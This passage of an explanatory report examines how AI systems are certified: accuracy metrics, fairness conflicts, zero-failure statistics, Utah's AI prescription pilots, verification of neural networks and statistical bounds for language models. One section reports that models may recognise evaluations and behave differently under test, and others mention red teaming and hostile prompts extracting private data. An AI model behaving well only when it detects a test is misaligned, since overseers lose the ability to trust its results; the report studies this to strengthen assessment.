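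The result also depends on who defines the right answer. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a Dutch study of IDx-DR found a sensitivity between 79% and 91%, depending on the standard used to grade the disease. With a pass mark of 85%, the choice of standard could decide whether the system passes.

Finally, neither metric counts patients for whom the system gives no result. In the trial, it gave a result for 96.1% of those with a complete grading, but staff could retake photographs and used drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of the patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a German diabetes hospital where staff used no drops and could not retake images that the system had rejected. Only 63.4% of 875 patients got a result. Their average age was 46, compared with 61 for patients whose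 images the system could not analyse and 64 for those from whom staff did not obtain a full set of images.

The German study does not refute the trial, because its conditions were harder and its patients included people with known eye disease. But the system served older people worst, as the emotion recogniser did, and a pass mark for sensitivity would not have revealed this. A clinic would also need to set a minimum share of patients who get a result.

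### What is an "appropriate" level of accuracy?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". It does not specify what level is appropriate or what to measure. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices developers must make, and argue that each involves value judgments as well as technical ones. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs.

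The developer first has to choose a metric. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can be almost meaningless for a rare disease. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 people have melanoma. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20 cases. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a needless referral the same weight. A developer could give missed cancers more weight, but would then have to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people deny that a death can be compared with a cost to the health system.

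If there are several metrics, the developer also has to decide how to balance them. A popular method combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose one program finds 90% of melanomas, but only half of its alarms are correct. Another finds 50% of melanomas, and 90% of its alarms are correct. Both have an F1 score of 0.64, although the second misses five times as many cancers. A variant called F2 gives recall more weight, and the programs' F2 scores are 0.78 and 0.55. Developers can instead report precision and recall separately, which shows the difference, but then each measure needs its own threshold.

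The third choice is how to measure. Test images should come from patients and cameras like those the software will be used with, but no test set can match the real population in every respect. A developer might get the proportions of women and of Black patients right and still have very few images of Black women. The software could then make many errors on their images without lowering the overall score much.

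Finally, assessors have to decide how well the system must perform. It seems natural to compare the software with a doctor, but they still have to choose between an average doctor and the best one. The threshold also depends on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that replaces a dermatologist's regular check-ups should perform better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. The same program, with the same test results, could therefore be good enough for one clinic but not for another.

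In early 2026, European standards bodies were working on a standard for accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to cover how to select and document metrics but to let providers set the limits. Providers of high-risk systems must in any case name their metrics, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups. This would put a figure such as the 45.61% for older people on record, but only if older people are considered a relevant group.

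### When fairness metrics conflict

Choosing a fairness metric is especially difficult because a system often cannot satisfy several reasonable ones at once. Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 definitions of fairness and ask developers to document how they handle conflicts between them. These conflicts can follow from simple arithmetic, so better engineering will not necessarily remove them.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for warehouse jobs that require experience with forklifts. Half of the men have it, but only a fifth of the women do. These shares are called base rates. An assessor sets two conditions for the tool that sorts the applications. It should miss the same share of qualified people in both groups, say 20%. An invitation should also be an equally reliable sign that someone is qualified, so 80% of the invited men and 80% of the invited women should be qualified.

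The first condition means that the tool invites 400 of the 500 qualified men and 160 of the 200 qualified women. The second means that those 400 men make up 80% of the men invited, so the tool also invites 100 unqualified men. By the same calculation, it invites 40 unqualified women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified and invited | 400 | 160 |
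| Unqualified and invited | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of those invited who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (share of the qualified whom the tool declines) | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate (share of the unqualified whom the tool invites) | 20% | 5% |

An unqualified man is therefore four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman. The general formula shows why:

false-alarm rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

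If a tool has the same precision and miss rate for both groups but their base rates differ, its false-alarm rates must also differ, except in extreme cases, such as when the tool never invites an unqualified person. The conflict also disappears if the base rates are equal.

The assessor could insist on equal false-alarm rates, but would have to give up something else. If the tool invited 20% of the unqualified women, as it does with unqualified men, it would invite 160 of them. Only half of the women invited would then be qualified, and recruiters might start to take invited women less seriously.

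In hiring, a false alarm benefits the applicant. But if a bank used a tool with the same error rates to flag people who will not repay a loan, the false alarms would be reliable borrowers, and the bank would turn away those in one group four times as often as those in the other.

New York City's metric adds another conflict. The tool in the example invites 50% of all men and 20% of all women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A defender of the tool would reply that it treats qualified women the same as qualified men. A critic could answer that employers seldom trained women to use forklifts, so women have less experience with them, and the tool perpetuates this disadvantage. Assessors can measure all of these rates with a test, but the results don't settle which argument is right.

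### Who may set the limits?

Providers set most limits today. They know their systems best, and they can adapt a limit to a particular use. But they also want to sell the system, and they seldom bear the consequences of its mistakes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the AI Act gives providers enough freedom to make choices that could lead to harm.

Standards bodies could publish common limits, but European ones usually avoid hard value judgments, and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates for so many uses. A public authority has a better claim to settle such questions because it answers, at least indirectly, to the people affected. The working group at the Schwartz Reisman Institute made a similar argument about the aims of certification. The FDA's role in the IDx-DR trial shows that a public authority can do this for a narrow task where doctors have an established way to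 grade the disease. Hiring has no comparable standard for who is qualified, and no authority could set a separate limit for every job.

Public authorities could sensibly choose the metric and set a minimum where mistakes can injure people or where the law already forbids discrimination. Providers could set the limits elsewhere, but they should write down the limits and their reasons before the test, and the certification body should be free to reject them. People affected by the system should also have a say, because they may notice a missing group or an unacceptable error that the provider and assessor have missed.

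For the emotion recogniser, this would have taken perhaps a page, written before the test, stating why 60% was enough, how large a gap between groups was acceptable, and whether people over 70 could use the installation. An older visitor could then have objected before the team declared the system good enough.

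## How much does a passed test guarantee?

An assessor tests a system on a limited number of cases, but buyers want to know how it will handle new ones. In the first section's test, the sorting tool passed with a gap of three points between 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women, below the limit of five. Another 1,000 applicants would have produced a different gap. Chance can easily move the result by four points in either direction in groups of this size, so the true gap could be anything from a one-point advantage for women to a seven-point disadvantage. The test therefore does not show that the gap will stay below five points in use.

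Adel and colleagues, of the UK's national measurement institute, stress that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. A certification scheme could require the whole range of plausible values to fall within the limit. If the measured gap was again three points, the laboratory would then need about 2,240 people in each group, instead of 500, to rule out a gap above five.

### What a clean record shows

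The simplest case is a test without any failures. If a system fails in a share *p* of all cases, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so a perfect score on 100 trials is weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%.

To find an upper bound, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

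(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The bound of 3% after 100 trials without a failure means that a system with a failure rate of 3% or more would pass all 100 at most 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower. A single failure raises the bound considerably. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs about 47,000 trials if one fails, instead of 30,000 if none do.

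Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small trials of new medical treatments. They warn researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. But a small trial can provide evidence that a treatment reduces harm if the existing rate of harm is high. Up to 31% of patients who receive initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and none of them lost hearing, researchers could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with it is below 31%.

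### The Utah prescription pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI system could prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system selects from a list of approved treatments for the skin. It does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot's legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes state rules for twelve months. The agreement expressly does not endorse the system, so it is not a certificate, but the pilot uses test results much as a certification scheme would.

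The company plans three stages, as Lund reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives somewhat different review intervals but describes the same gradual reduction in physician review.

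If the first 100 patients had no serious adverse events, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events would be about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it would be about 0.6%. That is reassuring for a mild treatment, but if the company then served 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 people with serious adverse events.

In the first stage, two physicians check each prescription, so a clean record shows that the AI and the physicians together did no serious harm, and these bounds do not apply to the AI alone. The AI's own record is its recommendations before the physicians correct them, and the rules allow disagreement in 5% of cases. With five disagreements among 100 patients, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 10%. In the third stage, the bound depends on the number of cases reviewed. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and physicians find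 no errors in a random sample of 100, that month's bound is again 3%.

A record can also be clean because nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long a study's researchers looked for harm. A patient who gets a rash might stop using the cream and delete the app without reporting the rash.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how much a test result can depend on what is measured. Before launch, the company's data showed its AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of use, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program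 in Utah* reports. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. The 99% and 91% figures may not measure quite the same thing, so they do not prove that the system did worse in use. The second review suggests that some of the first disagreements were matters of opinion or mistakes by the first physician.

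"95% agreement" is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with each other, as well as the results that triggered each new stage.

### Why claims about small groups are weaker

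The first 100 acne patients might include ten with dark skin, on which inflammation can look different. If the system made no mistakes with these ten, the upper bound on its failure rate for this group would be 26%, compared with 3% for all patients. If 50 of the 500 patients in the next stage had dark skin, making no mistakes with them would lower the group's bound to 5.8%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, likewise applies the rule of 3 ÷ *n* to age and gender subgroups.

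A smaller sample also guarantees less when a test does find failures. The sorting tool invited 865 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, or 86.5%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 89%. Suppose 40 of these applicants were women over fifty and the tool invited 34 of them, or 85%. The 95% interval for this group runs from about 71% to 93%. The tool might therefore reject more than a quarter of qualified women over fifty, even though its invitation rate for them in the test was almost the same as the overall rate.

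Assessors can solve this by including more people from small groups than a random sample would contain. They need to choose the groups before the test, because if they check twenty groups at 95% confidence, they should expect about one interval to miss the true value.

### When failures must be extremely rare

For an aircraft's flight controls, even 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a roughly 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

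No test of practical length can show that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

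The problem is milder for cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Finding and repairing faults does not remove this limit, because frequent faults appear first and later ones take ever longer to find. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A repair can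 also introduce a new fault, which is one reason a changed system may need a new assessment.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he thinks they should, because they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years.

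The sorting tool is closer to this exception than to an aircraft. It could process 30,000 applications overnight. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the test. If recruiters need five minutes per application, they will spend 2,500 hours judging all 30,000.

**Earlier evidence** can replace some of the trials. In a simple statistical model, it counts as extra trials, so if experience with similar systems is worth 20,000 clean trials, another 10,000 will support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The 20,000 is hard to justify, since a new system may fail in ways that the old ones did not. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to validate the most demanding requirements. Without earlier evidence, someone who initially considers every failure rate equally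 likely should, after 500 clean trials, see only about a 50% chance that the next 500 will also be clean.

A car company can simulate more miles in a day than its fleet drives in a year, but those miles are evidence only about situations the simulator reproduces. Suppose the simulator leaves out events that occur on one in 10,000 real trips, such as a mattress falling from a lorry. Even a billion simulated trips without a failure cannot then show that the real failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the car might fail on every real trip where such an event occurs.

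**Staged release** gathers evidence from real use while limiting the number of people at risk. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes this approach in Utah's Doctronic pilot, where physicians review the first 250 patients' cases before the renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. It suits failures that are minor or that a physician can correct. It works badly if the first failure would be a disaster, because early stages without a failure cannot rule out a rare one.

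Engineers can also make the question easier to answer by keeping a critical system simple. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs that have few interacting parts, have reliability that people can analyse, and suit mathematical guarantees that do not depend on the number of trials run.

### Do the test cases resemble real use?

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

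Distribution shift is a difference between the test cases and the cases in use, and it can change the results even if the system stays the same. Suppose the sorting tool makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary applications and 20% of unusual ones, such as those from career changers. If unusual applications make up 2% of the test, the tool's overall error rate is 1.4%. After a local factory closes, they might make up 20% of the applications, and the error rate would rise to 4.8%. A larger test with the same 2% share would estimate the 1.4% rate more precisely, but it would not predict the 4.8% rate.

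An assessor who has tested both kinds of application separately can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix. This is another reason to report results by group, as the emotion recogniser's figure for people over 70 shows. But recalculation fails if the new cases belong to an untested group. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that an assurance holds only in its intended context. They want assessors to state what an assurance does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in that context.

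The trials must also be independent. If 250 patients each receive a first prescription and an identical refill, and the refill is wrong whenever the first prescription is, the pilot's 500 prescriptions count as only 250 trials. A record with no errors then gives a bound of 1.2%, twice the 0.6% that 500 independent trials would give.

### What if someone tries to make the system fail?

Random trials measure how often a system fails by accident, but an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Ordinary users might never notice, but an attacker whose program tries 1,000 random inputs per second would find a failure in about 17 minutes on average, and could then use it repeatedly. Attackers who know something about the system can search faster. Adel and colleagues mention that imperceptible changes to an image can make a neural network classify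 it differently.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the Doctronic pilot after about three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and noted that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. These findings are compatible because most patients have no reason to deceive a system that renews their blood pressure medication.

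Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can show that a weakness exists, but a red team that finds nothing has not established a bound on the failure rate like 3 ÷ *n*. The result depends on the team's skill, time and access to the system, so a certificate that relies on red teaming should describe all three. It should also count any weakness found as a failure, however rarely ordinary users would come across it.

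### Has the system seen the test before?

An AI system can pass a test without having the ability it measures if its training data include the test cases, just as a student who has seen the exam questions can get full marks without understanding the subject. This problem is known as contamination, and TÜV Austria's auditors found a version of it in systems already in production. Language models are especially exposed because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text and may unknowingly include some of the many public tests and answers posted there.

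Contamination can also happen gradually, without any test case entering the training data. A provider that adjusts its system after each failure and retakes the same test learns a little about the test each time. After enough rounds, the system may do better on the cases in the test without having improved on others.

A passed test guarantees less if the provider can retake it, even with new cases each time. A system that fails in 3% of cases has just under a 5% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure. A provider allowed twenty attempts would have a 62% chance of passing at least once, and a certificate that mentioned only the last attempt would look as good as one earned on the first. In a staged release, a company could gain a similar advantage by extending a stage until it got a good run of results.

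Certification bodies can guard against this by keeping test cases secret, replacing them regularly and recording every attempt. But outsiders cannot check whether secret cases are fair or their answers correct. A reasonable compromise is for the body to publish how it selects its cases, along with a few examples, and to release the rest once it stops using them.

### Does the system behave the same when nobody is testing it?

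In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. The test results were accurate but did not apply to cars on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, for example because its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests, or because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

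This problem applies more to general-purpose language models and AI agents than to the sorting tool or IDx-DR, which have little opportunity to distinguish a test from a normal case. In system cards from 2026, the reports they publish about new models, developers describe signs that models recognise some evaluations as evaluations. A newer model can show more of these signs than its predecessor. Good results could therefore have an explanation other than good behaviour in general. The signs do not prove that models behave worse when they think the situation is real, since a model may recognise a test and act exactly as it otherwise would.

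Test recognition can severely weaken the zero-failure bound. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests but recognises 900 of them, and would behave well in any test it recognised. Only the other 100 tests are informative, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the model recognised every test, running more would not help. Assessors usually do not know how many tests a model has recognised, because it may recognise a test without mentioning this in its output.

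Assessors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use, and they can compare its behaviour in tests it seems to recognise with its behaviour in others. They can also review real cases after release, as physicians do in Utah. If the reviewers choose their sample only after the system has handled the cases, it cannot tell which ones they will check. But by then its decisions have affected people.

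## Can a property be proved instead of tested?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. To prove something about a neural network, a developer has to specify the exact network, a set of inputs, and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. Suppose the sorting tool reads an applicant's years of experience as a number from 0 to 40. The developer might prove that version 2.1 never lowers a score when that number rises and everything else stays the same. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would show only that such failures are probably rarer than 1 in 10,000, whereas the proof would rule them out. But the proof would not apply to version 2.2, and it would not show whether the tool gives experience the right weight.

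*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses an example small enough to check by hand. The network has one input, *x*, and two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is the first minus the second. If *x* is zero or positive, the output is *x* − 0 = *x*. If *x* is negative, the output is 0 − (−*x*) = *x*. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which proves that the output always equals the input.

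A ReLU is a unit in a neural network that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### The collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice between the tested points.

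Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If none can exist, the property holds. The program avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases by temporarily letting ReLUs take inconsistent values and repairing them one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs. It also calculates limits on each ReLU's value and drops the negative case if the value must be positive. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs had to be split.

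The team checked ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving in certain ways. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it checked. Checking another property took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table, a fault the engineers planned to fix by retraining.

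In the most instructive result, 35 networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score for distant, slower aircraft. The engineers decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they dropped the property and kept the networks. Katz and colleagues also note that their program rounds numbers to save time, so its results are not fully guaranteed against rounding errors.

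### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Such programs are called verifiers, and their developers compete every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also handled much larger networks.

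| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
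| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify partly because they contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation than the older image classifier, and each kind needs its own treatment. Size is also an obstacle, since *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts modern generative models at billions to trillions of parameters. The sentence classifiers in the table do not overcome these obstacles, because a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers and the verifier checks only the small network that reads the list.

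Provable networks also tend to be less accurate. The competition included one trained to be easy to verify. It classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0% that changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value would not alter the answer. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design got 57.2% right and 35.5% provably right.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the worst verifier had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the people who set the problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.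 Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. A certification body would be wise to wait for that, or at least to run two unrelated verifiers.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the size problem by using only the network's outputs. They make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, run the network on all of them and take the most common answer. Their guarantee applies to the most common answer, not to the network's answer on the original image.

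Suppose a network classifies images of the retina as "healthy" or "diseased". Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces noisy copies of an image. For one image, the network labels a noisy copy "diseased" with probability at least *p*, which is more than one half. An attacker then changes the original image. The size of the change, *d*, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. How large must *d* be to make "healthy" the more likely answer on noisy copies?

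The proof has to cover the worst network that is consistent with *p*. The attacker's change makes noisy images that lie in its direction more likely and those on the opposite side less likely. The worst network therefore answers "diseased" only on the opposite side, up to a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that side to have probability *p*, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image. Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The change moves the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by *d*, so:

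probability of "diseased" after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ)

This stays above one half as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive, which means:

d < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. No change shorter than that can flip the vote.

In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The bound stays below 1 even if all the copies agree, just as passing every test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right and certified on 49% of test images. For a radius of 3.0, the figure was 12%. Larger radii need more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

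### Is a small change in pixels the right property?

A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, allows each value to change by less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps. If a clinic buys a brighter lamp and every value rises by ten steps, the length of the change is about 15, thirteen times the radius. A certifier of a retina scanner would care much more about that lamp, blur, narrow pupils and unfamiliar cameras than about tiny changes that only an attacker would make.

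The guarantee also covers only consistency, not correctness. A program that answers "healthy" for every patient is perfectly robust, because no change to an image can alter its answer.

Some researchers try to prove more realistic properties. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves, but only by around a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network generates realistic distortions, such as slanted handwriting, and the proof covers only the distortions that network can produce. Realistic properties are easier to state for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation directly.

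### Statistical certificates for language models

It is hard even to define the set of inputs that a proof about a language model should cover. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that proofs based on a model's inner workings do not scale, and that outsiders lack access to those workings for most leading models. They also consider some failures inevitable because there are so many possible prompts. They therefore estimate how often a model fails on a defined distribution of prompts. Their programming language, Lumos, lets an assessor describe the distribution, draws independent prompts from it and calculates a confidence interval from the share of acceptable responses.

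*BEAVER* (2025) adds a stricter step by calculating fixed bounds on the model's risk for each prompt instead of sampling a few responses. Only the choice of prompts remains random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a single prompt. Its algorithm first explores the continuations most likely to lead to harm, so it can find a useful lower bound even when harm is very rare.

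| Work | What the certificate covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Driving scenes with a right turn in the rain | Qwen-VL gives incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Hostile prompts that ask for private email information | Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing it |
| *BEAVER* | Hostile contexts that try to extract private information, with a sample of 300 | At least 42% are risky for each of five models |
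| Nazeri and colleagues | All possible responses to one prompt | Lower bounds on the chance of harm, even where it is extremely small |

All these results are lower bounds on failure, which can justify refusing a certificate but not granting one. To grant one, a certification body would need an upper bound, such as "harmful in at most 0.1% of cases". The same sampling methods can supply that if a model does well enough.

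The figures also depend on who designs the distribution of prompts. A provider could fill it with easy prompts and get an excellent certificate, and even a fair distribution will go out of date when attackers invent new tricks. Lumos at least lets an assessor read and change the program that generates the prompts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not just its outputs. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

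Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that ACAS Xu's networks give, but they did not prove that aircraft following this advice avoid each other. For that proof, the world model would have to describe how both aircraft move and how quickly they respond. The specification might require them to stay at least 150 metres apart, and the verifier would have to prove that they do.

Nobody can prove that the world model or the specification is right. No theorem guarantees that another pilot will fly as the equations assume. The ACAS Xu engineers were specifying properties for a narrow problem that they understood well, yet they abandoned one of their ten properties for 35 networks. Broader aims are much harder to specify. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) points out that general ethical rules are abstract and depend on context, so programmers can implement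 only one reduced interpretation of them. People can easily agree on "do no harm", but a verifier needs a definition of harm that covers every situation the system can meet.

Supporters can reply that every safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, and that the proposal at least makes them explicit, so experts can criticise and test them. The world model can allow for any turn the other aircraft is physically capable of, so it need not predict exactly what the pilot does. The specification can concentrate on a few severe harms. During use, a monitor can compare events with the world model and hand control to a simpler system if the two diverge. Amo Alonso and Pavone likewise argue that training cannot anticipate every context, so reliable behaviour requires corrections while a model is running.

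This reply is convincing for aircraft, power grids and insulin pumps, which engineers can already describe with good equations. It is much weaker for a chatbot that advises someone about a divorce, because nobody has a mathematical model of how the conversation will affect that person's life.

### Proofs about the software around a model

Ordinary software is much easier to specify than a learned model, though proofs about it have traditionally taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Once a proof exists, a program can check it mechanically, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it, whether a person or an AI model. They do have to read the exact statement that was proved. A proof might show, for example, that a program for opening documents never crashes with a memory error, but only for files up to a certain size.

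Such proofs could show that the code which opens uploaded CVs does not let an attacker take over the employer's computer, but they cannot show that the sorting tool treats women fairly. A provider could also move some safety rules out of the model and into ordinary code. If that code sends the rejection letters, a developer might prove that it never sends one until a recruiter has clicked "confirm", whatever the model recommends. The hard stops in Utah's Doctronic pilot serve the same purpose. For AI agents, which can delete files or spend money, a proof about the software that grants permissions may be more useful than any available proof about the model.

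### Explanation tools as evidence

Some developers hope to learn what a model does from explanation tools. A common one, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. For example, it might attribute the sorting tool's decision to decline an applicant mainly to her postcode.

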